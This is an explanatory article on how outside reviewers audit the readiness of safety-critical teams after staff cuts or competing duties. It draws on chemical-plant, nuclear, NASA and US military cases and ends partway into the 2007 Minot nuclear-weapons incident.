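# External readiness audits of safety-critical teams: methods, independence and reviewer conflicts

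## What a readiness audit of a safety team is

A readiness audit is a structured check, by someone outside a team, of whether that team could do its job if the need arose today. The reviewer judges the team against criteria stated in advance, relying on evidence he or she has gathered or verified. Nuclear regulators, chemical companies and armed forces have run such checks for decades, under various names. Developers of the most capable AI models began using them much later. An audit becomes more urgent when an organisation cuts the team's staff or gives its members other work, because the team may no longer be able to cope.

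Safety-critical teams are specialised units whose failure to act in time could let a severe accident happen or grow. The emergency crew at a nuclear power plant works out what is wrong with a reactor, limits the damage and tells local authorities what the public should do. In a refinery's control room, a few operators on each shift watch for vessels that are overfilling or overheating and shut the unit down before one bursts. Some AI developers have a team, such as the one OpenAI called Preparedness, that tests new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and advises on whether to release them. Nothing goes badly wrong for most of the year in these settings, so the teams can look available for other work.

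### Ready for what, how soon and for how long

Readiness is a team's ability to perform a given task, within a set time and for a set duration, with the people and resources it has now. An auditor needs to know the task, time and duration before starting. A crew of five may be able to shut down a reactor within minutes but unable to staff a week-long emergency in shifts, so calling it "ready" tells a reader little unless the task is named.

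The questions about task and speed come from the political scientist Richard Betts's *Military Readiness* (1995), which asks three questions of any force: ready for when, ready for what, and readiness of what? In *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, a review of Betts's book for The Strategy Bridge, the US Army strategist Daniel Sukman uses the example of Task Force Smith, the American unit sent from Japan to Korea in 1950. It was ready to deploy quickly but unfit for its task, which was combat.

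By "of what", Betts meant which units and capabilities a country should keep ready. An audit of a single team settles that by naming the team. The question about endurance comes from other sources. *The Chickens Are Ready to Eat*, a commentary on defence reform in War on the Rocks, calls for forces that are "ready and sustainable", which treats endurance as separate from readiness. The American rule on nuclear emergency plans, in eCFR's *Emergency plans*, covers all three matters. It requires enough staff on shift at all times for the first response in key functions, "timely augmentation" of that response, and organisations with the staff to keep adding to it "on a continuous basis". These standards give no number of minutes or days, so someone has to set those figures before anyone can check whether a team meets them.

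Betts also distinguished operational readiness, which is what a unit can do now, from structural readiness, which concerns the size and make-up of the whole force. Spending on one can leave less money for the other. The same distinction applies to a safety team after redundancies. The remaining crew may perform as well as ever on the night shift, even though the people who would have relieved it have gone.

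### Four things that resemble readiness

People judge a team's readiness by its compliance, headcount, individual competence and safety culture because these often accompany readiness. An accident at a chemical plant shows how three of them can be misleading.

On 15 November 2014 about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped at DuPont's insecticide unit in La Porte, Texas, and killed four workers. According to *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the site's emergency team had about 60 members, who held certificates in firefighting, rescue, hazardous materials or emergency medicine. Although the members were individually competent, 35 minutes passed between the call for help and the time the team first entered the building to look for the missing.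 The caller had asked for "rescue people", which the team took to mean ropes and harnesses, so it arrived without the gear for a chemical release. The truck that carried its breathing apparatus would not start. Armies have the same problem on a larger scale, as Sukman notes that a brigade can have every platoon and company trained and never have exercised as a brigade.

Compliance means meeting the written requirement. The La Porte team had no training in the hazards of each production unit and relied on a "process coordinator" from the unit for that knowledge. The coordinator on the night of the release was the shift supervisor, who was among the dead. The unit's emergency manual named a primary and a secondary backup, so an auditor checking for named deputies would have found them. But both worked the day shift, and neither was on site when the accident happened early on a Saturday morning.

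The Japanese navy misjudged its strength in 1944 by relying on headcount. Sukman recounts that it sent large numbers of inexperienced airmen in its hurry to get pilots and fighters to the Marianas. The Americans shot them down so easily that the battle became known as the "Marianas Turkey Shoot".

Safety culture, the shared attitudes of a workforce towards risk, is the hardest of the four to separate from readiness. A 2012 survey rated La Porte "World Class", the top of five grades, but it covered only personal safety, meaning injuries to individual workers. It left out process safety, the containment of dangerous materials, and the CSB judged the site's process-safety culture to be weak. La Porte is therefore an imperfect example, because its culture was weak in the kind of safety that the emergency called for. The distinction still holds, because the truck needed a new alternator, battery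 cable and belts, and better attitudes alone would not have repaired it.

### Audits, inspections and other reviews

*Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) defines a process-safety audit as a systematic examination of how far an organisation conforms to set standards and recognised good practice, with a view to improvement. A readiness audit is narrower and has to judge a team by how it performs its task, because an audit of conformance alone could have passed the La Porte manual.

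Inspection differs from audit mainly in that an inspector acts for an authority that can demand entry and order changes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reactor operators to tighten their emergency arrangements. NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) lists among the measures a staffing review to make sure that emergency responders had no other duties that would prevent them from responding. The commission then inspected the operators' emergency programmes.

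In a peer review, people who do the same job at another organisation assess the team. They know the work and can spot bad habits quickly, but they usually can't compel anything and may expect the team to review them in turn. Accident investigators arrive after the harm. The CSB, for instance, looks for causes and issues recommendations, but it has no enforcement powers, and by law its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages. Investigators have a large advantage over auditors because they know what the emergency demanded, whereas an auditor has to choose the scenario in advance and may choose the wrong one.

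Model evaluation, which is specific to AI, examines a model rather than the safety team. Evaluators give the model tasks to test what it can do or tends to do. Their results may show that a developer's safety team has urgent work ahead, but not whether the team has the hours, skills and authority to do it. A company can publish a thorough evaluation of a model while the people who ought to act on it are busy with other work.

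Reviewers also sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the organisation checks itself, even if the staff who do it come from another department. A second-party review comes from a body with a stake in the result, such as a customer checking a contractor or a parent company checking a subsidiary. A third-party review comes from a body that is neither the organisation itself nor its customer, owner or supplier. The organisation can still influence a third-party reviewer, since it may well choose and pay the reviewer, which is one of several kinds of conflict of interest.

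### The argument for an outside reviewer

The general case for outside review has three premises: insiders have reasons to overstate their readiness, disasters are too rare to correct those overstatements, and an outsider can see the difference between reported and actual readiness. All three are plausible but need qualifying.

The frankest evidence on insiders' motives comes from the US Army, where commanders rate the readiness of their own units. Wong and Gerras (2015) argued in *Lying to Ourselves* that officers routinely vouch for things they know to be untrue. Both men were former officers who worked at the Army War College. They spoke with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders at Carlisle Barracks. The officers tended to begin with denials, but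 after about twenty minutes they would start to talk of "fudging" and "checking the box", and then give examples.

According to Wong and Gerras, the cause is largely a shortage of time. A 2002 War College study found that headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in 256 available days. Commanders could not do it all and could seldom admit this, so they reported that they had done it. One captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times to get a certificate for each member. For months, another had reported 90 per cent of his unit's vehicles as ready, though he believed they would all break down if ordered to move. Pentagon staff officers who received such figures said they did not trust them.

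Wong and Gerras do not give an exact number of participants, explain how they chose them, or calculate a rate of false reporting. Their evidence supports the claim that false reporting was familiar across several ranks and posts, but it cannot show what share of the Army's reports was false. A senior officer told them that units left contacts with the enemy unreported to avoid the slide presentation that each one required, and a captain admitted falsifying a report on a possible brain injury to keep a lieutenant with his platoon. These accounts weaken some officers' claim that they reported accurately when it counted, as in a request to evacuate casualties. A safety team might make the same claim about its own core work.

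The habit also exists outside armies. Four months before the La Porte accident, a front-line supervisor there complained in an interview that the site spent its effort on keeping the incident numbers down: "We just have to make it look good." The CSB thought the plant's bonus scheme may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses.

The main objection is that insiders sometimes have reason to understate readiness. A team that wants more money or staff benefits from looking stretched. In his foreword to Hull's *Ready or Not* (2026), a book on how the American military measures readiness, Betts complains that people in defence debates use the word to support whatever position they already hold. Wong and Gerras give an example of both understatement and overstatement. American officers who rated the readiness of partner forces abroad tended to mark them down on arriving and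 up again before going home. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that self-reports follow the incentives of whoever writes them. A reviewer who marked every self-assessment down a grade would therefore rate some teams too low.

Only a real disaster fully tests whether a safety team is ready, and disasters are rare. If the emergency a team exists to handle has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, a team that could not cope at all would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without facing it, and its record would then look the same as an excellent team's.

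Smaller events do happen much more often than major accidents, and they carry information, but people learn from them only if someone records them and draws the conclusion. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, followed years of such events. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts more than 80 hydrocarbon releases there in 2000–2001 and eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving blowdown drums, vessels that receive discharged liquid and vapour. BP's staff did not effectively report the blowdown incidents. People can also misread frequent warnings. At La Porte, 32 gas alarms went off in the 17 hours before the fatal release, and operators attributed them to the repair work then under way.

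The remaining premise, that an outsider will see the problems, is the weakest of the three. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what audits could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure, including misjudging how serious a threat was, letting known problems get worse, concentrating on paperwork at the expense of operations, and missing a danger while praising the site's performance. Every site in the sample went on to have an accident, and investigators judged the audits with hindsight, so the study gives no failure rate for audits in general. It does show that an audit can leave people more confident but no better informed. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for this kind of safety work,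 which produces assurance without the evidence to warrant it.

La Porte had a third-party audit of this kind in 2007, under the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme. The auditors passed the methyl mercaptan detectors because they existed, without asking whether the system could protect anyone. The alarms were set to sound at 25 parts per million, more than double the legal ceiling for exposure. They showed only on a control board, with no light or siren in the building where the gas would collect.

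Insiders had already found important problems. DuPont's own auditors flagged the building's ventilation as a safety concern about five years before the accident, and the company never resolved it, though CSB doubted that working fans would have prevented a lethal atmosphere, given the size of the release. After a drill seven months before the accident, staff recommended floor plans for emergency responders. Nobody drew them up, and during the search an operator spent about an hour and a half drawing the building from memory. At Texas City, too, management had received warnings of a possible major incident from internal studies. In cases like these, an outside reviewer who only noticed the same gap would have added little. An outside report would have been more useful if it went to someone who could make the managers act on it, such as a regulator or the board.

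## Judging whether a team is still large and skilled enough after cuts

To judge a cut, an outsider has to know how many people the team needed before it, with what skills, and why. Operators of British nuclear sites must keep a record of this. Condition 36 of their site licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out for inspectors in *LC 36*, requires them to provide enough money and people to run the site safely and to control any change in structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR can order an operator to halt a reorganisation and not resume it without ONR's consent, so it can step in before the staff have left.

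### The staffing baseline

A staffing baseline is the documented minimum of posts and skills that an organisation needs to stay safe. The British "nuclear baseline" covers the organisation needed to keep a reactor safe for years, which is much larger than the crew needed to shut it down. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (Safety Directors Forum, 2025) uses the industry's term for this larger group, the "fully capable organisation".

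The operator derives the baseline from the work, not from its existing organisation chart. Under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), it first identifies the activities that could affect nuclear safety, immediately or years later. These include running the control room, maintaining equipment, writing the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe), supervising contractors and responding to emergencies. The operator then names the roles these activities require, continuing down the hierarchy until it reaches jobs with no effect on nuclear safety, because a fitter's mistake can endanger a plant just as a manager's can.

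Roles then have to be assigned to posts. A role is a particular responsibility, such as leading the emergency team, while a post is a position on the organisation chart, and one post-holder may have several roles. ONR's conditions are that nobody should both carry out and oversee an activity, and that each post-holder must have time for all the roles they might have to perform at once. The second condition is the one to check after redundancies, when the leavers' roles pass to those who stay.

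The last step is to set the number of people for each post. According to the Safety Directors Forum, an established site can rely on evidence such as overtime, workload and maintenance backlogs at past staffing levels, while a new site can use figures from similar plants or work them out from first principles. ONR does not expect a detailed task analysis for every post, which it considers impracticable, and puts more weight on indicators like these. However, they are weak evidence about emergencies, because a short backlog only shows that a team copes with its ordinary work, and a plant that has never had a serious accident has no record of the overtime one would require.

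ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023) directs inspectors to look for task and workload analysis of the most safety-significant jobs, and for evidence that the smallest permitted shift could handle the most demanding event in the safety case. The most demanding event may not be the most dangerous, because a lesser fault with no clear procedure can require more decisions from the crew than a serious one they have rehearsed.

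ONR also tells inspectors that the person filling a post must realistically be able to do the work. Inspectors look for roles that depend on one person, which the industry calls "singletons", as well as approaching retirements and roles held by contractors. An absence of more than four weeks calls for a formal risk assessment. Inspectors also check that the operator has justified the size of its organisation rather than presuming that the present size is right.

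### Hours and skills in a team cut from 14 to 11

Suppose a team has to staff two posts around the clock. Each post needs 168 hours a week, or 336 for both. Someone on a 40-hour contract supplies fewer than 40 hours because of leave, sickness and training. The industry calls the proportion that remains the "utilisation factor". At 80 per cent, each person supplies 32 usable hours. The original team of 14 supplied 448 hours, and the 11 who remain after the cut supply 352, which is still enough to cover both posts.

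But one of the posts needs a specialist, and only four of the 11 qualify.

| Test | Hours needed a week | People | Hours supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both posts | 336 | 11 | 352 | 16 spare |
| Specialist post | 168 | 4 | 128 | 40 short |

The team fails on skill. Its other seven members supply 224 hours a week for a post that needs 168, but none of them can stand in for a specialist. To close the gap with overtime, the four specialists would have to average 42 hours a week at the post after allowing for leave, almost a third more than they work there now. Their training would be on top of that. ONR treats high overtime as a sign of a staffing problem. It also cites an American review which found that fatigue from shifts of more than 12 hours can more than double the probability of human error.

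Training would be a better remedy. If two of the seven non-specialists qualified as specialists, the six specialists would supply 192 hours, enough to cover the 168 hours of their own post and give 24 to the ordinary post. The other five people would supply 160, bringing the ordinary post to 184 hours, more than the 168 it needs. The team could recover without hiring anyone, provided that the specialists can also do the ordinary job. Until the two have qualified, though, the team is not ready, and an auditor should report it as not ready even if their training is already planned.

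The team also passes only narrowly on headcount. One long illness would cut the available time to 320 hours a week. If each person spent an hour and a half a week on other work, about 335 hours would remain, just under the requirement. A weekly total also doesn't show whether individual shifts have gaps or whether two people are enough when something goes wrong.

### How an operator grades a cut, and who must agree to it

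Condition 36 requires operators to classify organisational changes by their significance for safety, and most operators use four categories. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) illustrates these categories with examples, several about staff cuts.

| Category | Effect if the change goes wrong | Example of a cut | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety, with possible effects off the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a safety function | Must agree before the change proceeds |
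| 2 | Significant reduction, affecting much or all of a site | Significant reduction in a team with a health, safety or environmental role | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small reduction in a team | Can sample the operator's register and review the change first |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Reduction in a team with little or no such role | As for category 3 |

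The operator must grade a change by the harm it could do if badly planned or carried out, ignoring any intended safeguards. A manager therefore cannot get a lower grade by promising to retrain people later. In borderline cases, ONR expects the operator to choose the higher grade.

The cut from 14 to 11 would probably fall into category 2 if the team had an emergency role. But a manager who let the three people go over a year and registered each departure separately might present the cut as three small category 3 changes. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to search the register for linked changes that the operator should have assessed together. A long-standing vacancy may also trigger the process, but replacing one qualified person with another need not.

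Within the company, the person proposing a category 3 or 4 change may usually endorse it once someone independent has reviewed the category. A category 1 or 2 change needs the endorsement of someone who understands its full implications, usually a more senior manager, and may also go to the site's nuclear safety committee for advice. The proposal must include a risk assessment and an implementation plan, with early indicators of trouble such as overtime or training completed. ONR wants to be told about planned redundancies before statutory consultation with the workforce begins. It also advises operators to consult the people affected, who often know best what their jobs demand.

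The operator chooses the category of each change, which is the weak point. If it grades a cut too low, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) learns of it only if an inspector happens to find it in the register. ONR's right to agree to a change rests largely on "derived powers", which the operator writes into its own arrangements and which have no formal legal basis. ONR does have the legal power to order a halt to a change, but expects to use it rarely.

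ONR also sits on the industry working group that maintains the Safety Directors Forum's guide, and it tells inspectors to accept arrangements that follow the guide as sufficient for compliance. This brings practical knowledge into the standard, but it means the regulator helps the companies it inspects to define good practice. The broader principles behind ONR's guidance may soon change. They went out to consultation in July 2026, with a final version due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules for UK's nuclear ambition* (2026).

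### Trees and ladders: the British staffing assessment

Chemical plants in Britain have no equivalent of condition 36. Around 2000 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, noticed that a number of chemical sites were shrinking their operating teams and commissioned a method for assessing the reduced teams. The consultants Brabazon and Conlin published it in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations in the chemical and allied industries* (2001), Contract Research Report 348/2001. The method focuses on whether the staff on shift would detect a hazardous incident, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time.

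A facilitator with some knowledge of human factors assembles a group that includes experienced and inexperienced control-room operators from different shifts, the people who would help them in an incident, and managers who know the procedures and equipment. The group picks the scenarios, which must include those with the heaviest operator workload as well as those with the worst consequences. A group that tested only the site's largest possible explosion might overlook a smaller leak that kept three people busy in different places.

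The group then takes each scenario through eight "trees", which are branching sets of questions, most with yes-or-no answers. They test whether:

- skilled operators supervise the process continuously and can intervene;
- phone calls, paperwork and nuisance alarms are few enough that nobody misses a real alarm;
- the information needed for diagnosis is to hand, correct and intelligible;
- the control room has reliable links to staff out on the plant;
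- people whose help the operators need can arrive in time;
- somebody else calls the emergency services, so that the operators can concentrate on the plant.

In Brabazon and Conlin's example, the first question is whether someone is always in the control room. If the operator sometimes leaves, the group records where he goes and compares his longest absence with the shortest time in which an incident could become unrecoverable. The group also asks what would happen if he fell or stopped to deal with a fault, how an alarm would reach him, and whether there is a reliable backup. An arrangement without good answers fails, unless the site has a sufficient and robust justification. At La Porte, asking whether help could arrive in time would have shown that both backup coordinators worked only day shifts.

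Twelve "ladders" follow the trees and grade organisational factors such as fatigue, teamwork, training, change management, and operators' willingness to start emergency recovery. Each rung describes a practice, and a line across the ladder separates acceptable grades from unacceptable ones. On the bottom rung of the training ladder, new operators learn informally from their peers, with no structured programme. Higher up, anyone who covers the control room must have spent a minimum time there each month. On the next rung, all operators regularly practise major accidents on a simulator or at a desk. A site on the top rung reviews its training whenever it changes its staffing, and checks afterwards whether the change succeeded.

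To judge a cut, the group assesses the present arrangements, then the proposed ones, and revises the plan until the proposed arrangements score at least as well. It repeats the assessment within six months of the change. The comparison can mislead if the original arrangements were already poor, so an auditor needs to check both whether they passed and whether the score fell.

The method can show only that a given staffing arrangement is inadequate. It does not calculate a minimum or ideal number of staff, and the remedy may be a better alarm or a different division of work, with no extra people. Brabazon and Conlin judged it "robust and resistant to manipulation", citing the experience and comments of trial participants. That feedback supports the claim that the method is practical, but it is weaker evidence that a site which passes would control a real accident. The company also still supplies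 most of the people who answer the questions.

Regulators have nonetheless adopted it. HSE's *Human factors* lists the report as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change, and ONR includes the method among the ways to check a nuclear site's smallest shift. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) described its use at the Australian gas plant where an explosion killed two workers in 1998. The Safety Directors Forum cites Longford as a site that had transferred key expertise away without adequately considering the consequences. Conlin had helped devise the method, so its use at Longford was not an independent test.

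### The American check for colliding duties

US regulations require nuclear power plants to show, through a detailed analysis, that nobody on shift with an emergency function has other responsibilities that would keep them from performing it on time (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix E, Section IV.A.9). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote a procedure for this analysis, NEI 10-05, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed as one possible method.

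The analyst first lists the accidents to examine, with the safety document each comes from and the level of emergency the plant would declare. The sample list in NEI (2011) includes a large coolant pipe breaking, followed by a release of radioactivity, and a fire that forces the operators to leave the control room and shut the reactor down from elsewhere. For each accident, the analyst fills in a staffing form that matches the people on shift to the tasks they would have to perform. If one person has two tasks, the analyst must determine whether both could be needed at the same time.

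NRC's *Issue 175* records that some plants had given their operators fire-brigade and security duties. In a control-room fire, an operator in the fire brigade cannot both fight the fire and help shut down the reactor from a remote panel. The plant may therefore be a person short even with every licensed operator the rules require, because those rules set only a minimum for licensed operators and do not cover every action an event might require. The NRC allows a plant to assign emergency functions as additional duties only if it can support the claim that no credible accident would draw the person away from those functions.

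A staffing analysis gives only the operator's own view until someone else checks it. Under NRC's *Emergency Response Organization On-Shift Staffing and Augmentation Drills* (2011), inspectors at a new plant verify that the analysis is complete and shows no deficiencies before the plant loads fuel. They also have to determine for themselves whether the staffing is adequate.

NEI 10-05 covers the staff already on site when an accident begins, but some operators also used it to support requests to change how soon additional responders must arrive. The NRC found that a number of these requests did not properly justify the change. It explained that an NEI 10-05 evaluation would generally supply only "a portion of a basis" for such a proposal. The NRC also looked for a job task analysis or other evidence that the people on shift could perform their functions under the new arrangement.

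The American analysis is easier to audit than the British ladders because it checks whether tasks overlap, which has a yes-or-no answer. However, it omits much that the ladders cover, such as tiredness and skills weakened by lack of practice. Either method can find a fault on paper, but neither replaces an exercise in which the shift has to carry out the tasks.

### Dounreay, 1998

In May 1998 a digger cut through a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland, and left its fuel-handling area without power for 16 hours. The site already had a record of safety incidents, and the government shut it down. HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the forerunner of ONR, then audited it jointly with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. According to Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient study* (1998), the investigation took 19 days and produced 143 recommendations.

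The inspectors' remit covered staffing, as their terms of reference included "the effects of contractorisation" (Hansard, the official report of Parliament, 1998). They concluded that the site's owner, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), had weakened the site through organisational changes. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, summarised these as more contract staff, a loss of experienced workers and blurred responsibilities for health and safety. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, told The Independent that UKAEA was "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions. The Irish Times article *\`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* quotes the auditors as suspecting that UKAEA had run plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks".

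Williams also called the site "currently safe", and UKAEA emphasised a similar statement in its reply. The two judgements are compatible because a plant can be stable today while its owner no longer employs enough people who understand it. The audit was well suited to finding this weakness because it covered the whole organisation and its contractors. However, it could not establish how much of the trouble came from losing staff, since a report the year before had already described areas overflowing with waste.

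UKAEA had a strong reason to respond because the two regulators would decide when and on what terms the plant could restart. It published an action plan on 30 November 1998, the deadline. According to edie's *HSE/SEPA satisfied with progress at Dounreay*, the regulators' second annual progress report listed only nine recommendations as formally closed, though the regulators called the work satisfactory overall. HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* records 89 closed by 2001. Many of the other 54 concerned decommissioning and waste, which would take decades. The number of closed recommendations is therefore a poor guide to whether UKAEA had rebuilt its own expertise, the area the audit had criticised most.

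### British Energy, 1999

British Energy, which ran many of the country's nuclear power stations, shed just over 1,000 jobs after its privatisation in 1996, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). In March 1999 the inspectorate sent eleven inspectors to audit the company's two licensed businesses, and in May they visited some of its main contractors. The HSE report lists staff expertise retention and the use of contractors among the subjects they covered.

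No accident had prompted the visit. When a draft leaked, the inspectorate said that the stations were operating within acceptable safety cases and that it wanted to know how the cuts were affecting British Energy's ability to maintain its standards. "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late," it told Nuclear Engineering International. This is close to the purpose of a readiness audit. The inspectors' task was harder than at Dounreay because they had no failure to point to and had to base their argument on the state of the organisation.

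The inspectors' most telling criticism became public when NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, quoted a section of the report not meant for distribution. In it the inspectors wrote that the technical basis for continuing staff reductions "was not clear to us", and they noted plans for another 300 departures. NIRS had an interest in choosing the most damaging lines, but the passage still shows what an auditor can establish without a baseline. The inspectors could ask the company to show that its stations had enough people, and report that it had not done so, without having to prove that there were too few.

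The report came out in January 2000 with 103 recommendations. Williams said in Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* that the inspectorate would not approve any further reduction in safety-related staff until British Energy had dealt with the findings. He described progress as slower than he would have liked but "not unreasonable", and the magazine expected the last items to remain open until well into 2002. British Energy's delay in following the advice therefore also delayed its cuts. Few auditors can block an organisation's plans until it acts on their findings.

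### The space shuttle, 2000

During the launch of the shuttle *Columbia* in July 1999, a short circuit almost shut down an engine, and hydrogen leaked from another part of the propulsion system. Engineers then found damaged wiring in every shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet and commissioned a review by the Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, led by Henry McDonald. According to SpaceRef's *Executive Summary, Space Shuttle Independent Assessment team, Report to Associate Administrator* (2000), the team's members came from NASA, NASA's contractors and the Department of Defense, so it was independent in a looser sense than the British inspectors were. NASA gave the team a broad mandate, however. In his *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003*, McDonald recalled an instruction to recommend improvements "without regard to cost".

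Despite its members' ties to the programme, the review team criticised the job cuts. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the team had found that reductions at the Kennedy Space Center had eroded safety, and that the loss of skilled technicians had overburdened those who stayed. The team also cited poor morale and overconfidence in the shuttle's systems. In its published response, NASA instead emphasised that the team had endorsed further flights once the agency dealt with the most urgent recommendations, and had praised the workforce's skill and dedication.

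The team made 81 recommendations and gave most of them deadlines. Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000) lists four for completion before the next flight, 37 within four flights and 30 by January 2001. These deadlines let outsiders check whether NASA had acted before it took the next risk. NASA quickly began hiring 200 more workers, but Congress remained concerned about the workforce and asked its own auditors to examine the effects of the reductions. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000), published that August, has a subtitle calling for "continued attention" to staffing and safety upgrades.

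*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven of its crew, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The investigation board concluded that NASA's safety organisation lacked the resources and capability to be "an effective voice" on technical issues and mission operations. The Safety Directors Forum quotes this passage as a warning to the nuclear industry. The accident does not show that the job cuts caused the loss, or that the 2000 review had missed the decisive fault, since the wiring and the foam were separate problems.

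The board saw a problem of authority as well as a shortage of people. In its review of the findings, NASA acknowledged that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". The board wanted a technical authority, separate from the shuttle programme, with complete control over specifications and any exemptions from them, and a safety organisation with line authority over all levels of safety oversight. New technicians at Kennedy could relieve an overworked team there, but they could not give safety engineers the standing to challenge a decision during a flight. An audit that checked only hours and qualifications would have missed that weakness, so a reviewer also has to check whether the team has the authority to stop work.

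## When the same people are given a competing mission

A team can keep every post filled and still become less ready because its members spend part of the week on other work. That work is a competing mission if it takes time, training or attention from their safety task. If ten people each spend one day in five on it, the hours left for safety work equal those of eight full-time people. The organisation chart still shows ten, and since nobody has proposed a staffing cut, the regulator has no proposal to assess.

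When a second mission takes time from safety work, a busy team tends to give up practice for rare emergencies first, because daily duties have deadlines and somebody complains when they slip. If managers then promote people for success in the other work, ambitious staff move to it and take their experience with them. Senior managers focus on what they answer for each day, and eventually few of them know enough about the safety work to notice a decline.

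### What reviewers count

A staffing list shows none of this, so reviewers turn to records of how people spent their time and what they last practised.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed certifications | Skills that nobody has checked recently | The crew may still have the skill, and a valid certificate may rest on an easy test |
| Waivers | Requirements that managers have set aside under pressure | A strict organisation may record more of them than a lax one |
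| Hours by task | The share of the week that goes to the safety job | People estimate badly, and official figures may omit some work |
| Deferred training | Practice that other work has displaced | A short delay may do no harm |
| Vacant deputy posts | A lack of relief staff and successors | Some of the posts may be unnecessary |
| Staff counted against two duties | People who cannot do both jobs at once | The two duties may never coincide |

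American nuclear plants already check for conflicting duties, but their analysis covers the minutes after an accident begins, and a competing mission does much of its damage in the months before. The indicators are most useful when a reviewer can compare them with an earlier year or with a similar team that has only one mission.

### The US Navy's ships in Japan, 2015–2017

Two American destroyers based at Yokosuka, Japan, the USS *Fitzgerald* and the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017, killing 17 sailors. The crews' safety task was seamanship, which includes keeping clear of other traffic. It competed with the mission of spending the time on patrol that the Navy wanted from a smaller fleet. The Navy had 277 ships, down from 333 in 1998, but still kept about 100 deployed overseas.

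In May 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about the ships based in Japan after analysing Navy data and interviewing Navy officials. *Navy Readiness* (2017), GAO director John Pendleton's testimony to the Senate after the collisions, describes the findings. The Navy's planned schedule reserved 26 per cent of the time of cruisers and destroyers based in the United States for training. The schedule for those based in Japan allotted 67 per cent to deployment and 33 per cent to maintenance, which left no time for dedicated training. Crews there had to "train on the margins", as Navy personnel put it, by practising under way or in the short gaps between voyages.

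Between January 2015 and June 2017, the share of the Japan-based crews' warfare certifications that had expired rose from 7 to 37 per cent. These certifications cover seamanship as well as combat skills. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date, too long to be explained by late paperwork alone. Eight of the 11 ships had an expired certification in seamanship, according to The Maritime Executive. The television station TMJ4 reported that the most common reason was the ships' operational schedule. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reported that maintenance waivers were also increasing.

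The crews were also overworked. A Navy study in 2014 found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when planners allowed for 81. Ninety of those hours were productive work, 20 more than the standard week assumed. The Navy had cut crew sizes in the early 2000s to save money, without analysis to support the new sizes. GAO found that the ships' worsening condition eventually cost more than the smaller crews saved. An auditor who compared headcount with the Navy's standard would have missed much of the overload, because the standard was too low.

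These figures do not establish that missed training caused the collisions. Yokosuka was home to 13 of the Navy's 277 ships and to three of the four involved in serious accidents between January and August 2017. But ships based there spent more of their time deployed, and four accidents are too few to give a reliable rate. Pendleton was also speaking before the Navy had published its findings. After the second collision, the Navy had paused operations worldwide and ordered a review of a decade of incidents at sea. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, later provided firmer evidence of a link. It attributed the *McCain* collision to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the crew insufficiently trained.

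GAO's warning was early and specific, and the Defense Department agreed with its recommendations. In a 2015 reply quoted by The Maritime Executive, the department said the Navy knew the risk of basing ships overseas and had accepted it to provide "increased presence". The department also reported that year that it had new operating schedules, but those for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review in August 2017. By then it had implemented only one of 14 recent GAO recommendations on readiness. That count is a little unfair because three of the recommendations were a week old when Pendleton testified and four dated from May, but the department had still implemented only one of the seven older ones.

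### The US Air Force after Minot, 2007–2008

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without its crew knowing. Staff at Minot had changed which cruise missiles to move, but their daily work documents still listed the original ones. Four groups in turn should have checked whether the missiles were armed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the last to check, an officer in the bomber's crew, inspected only the rack of unarmed missiles. The weapons sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

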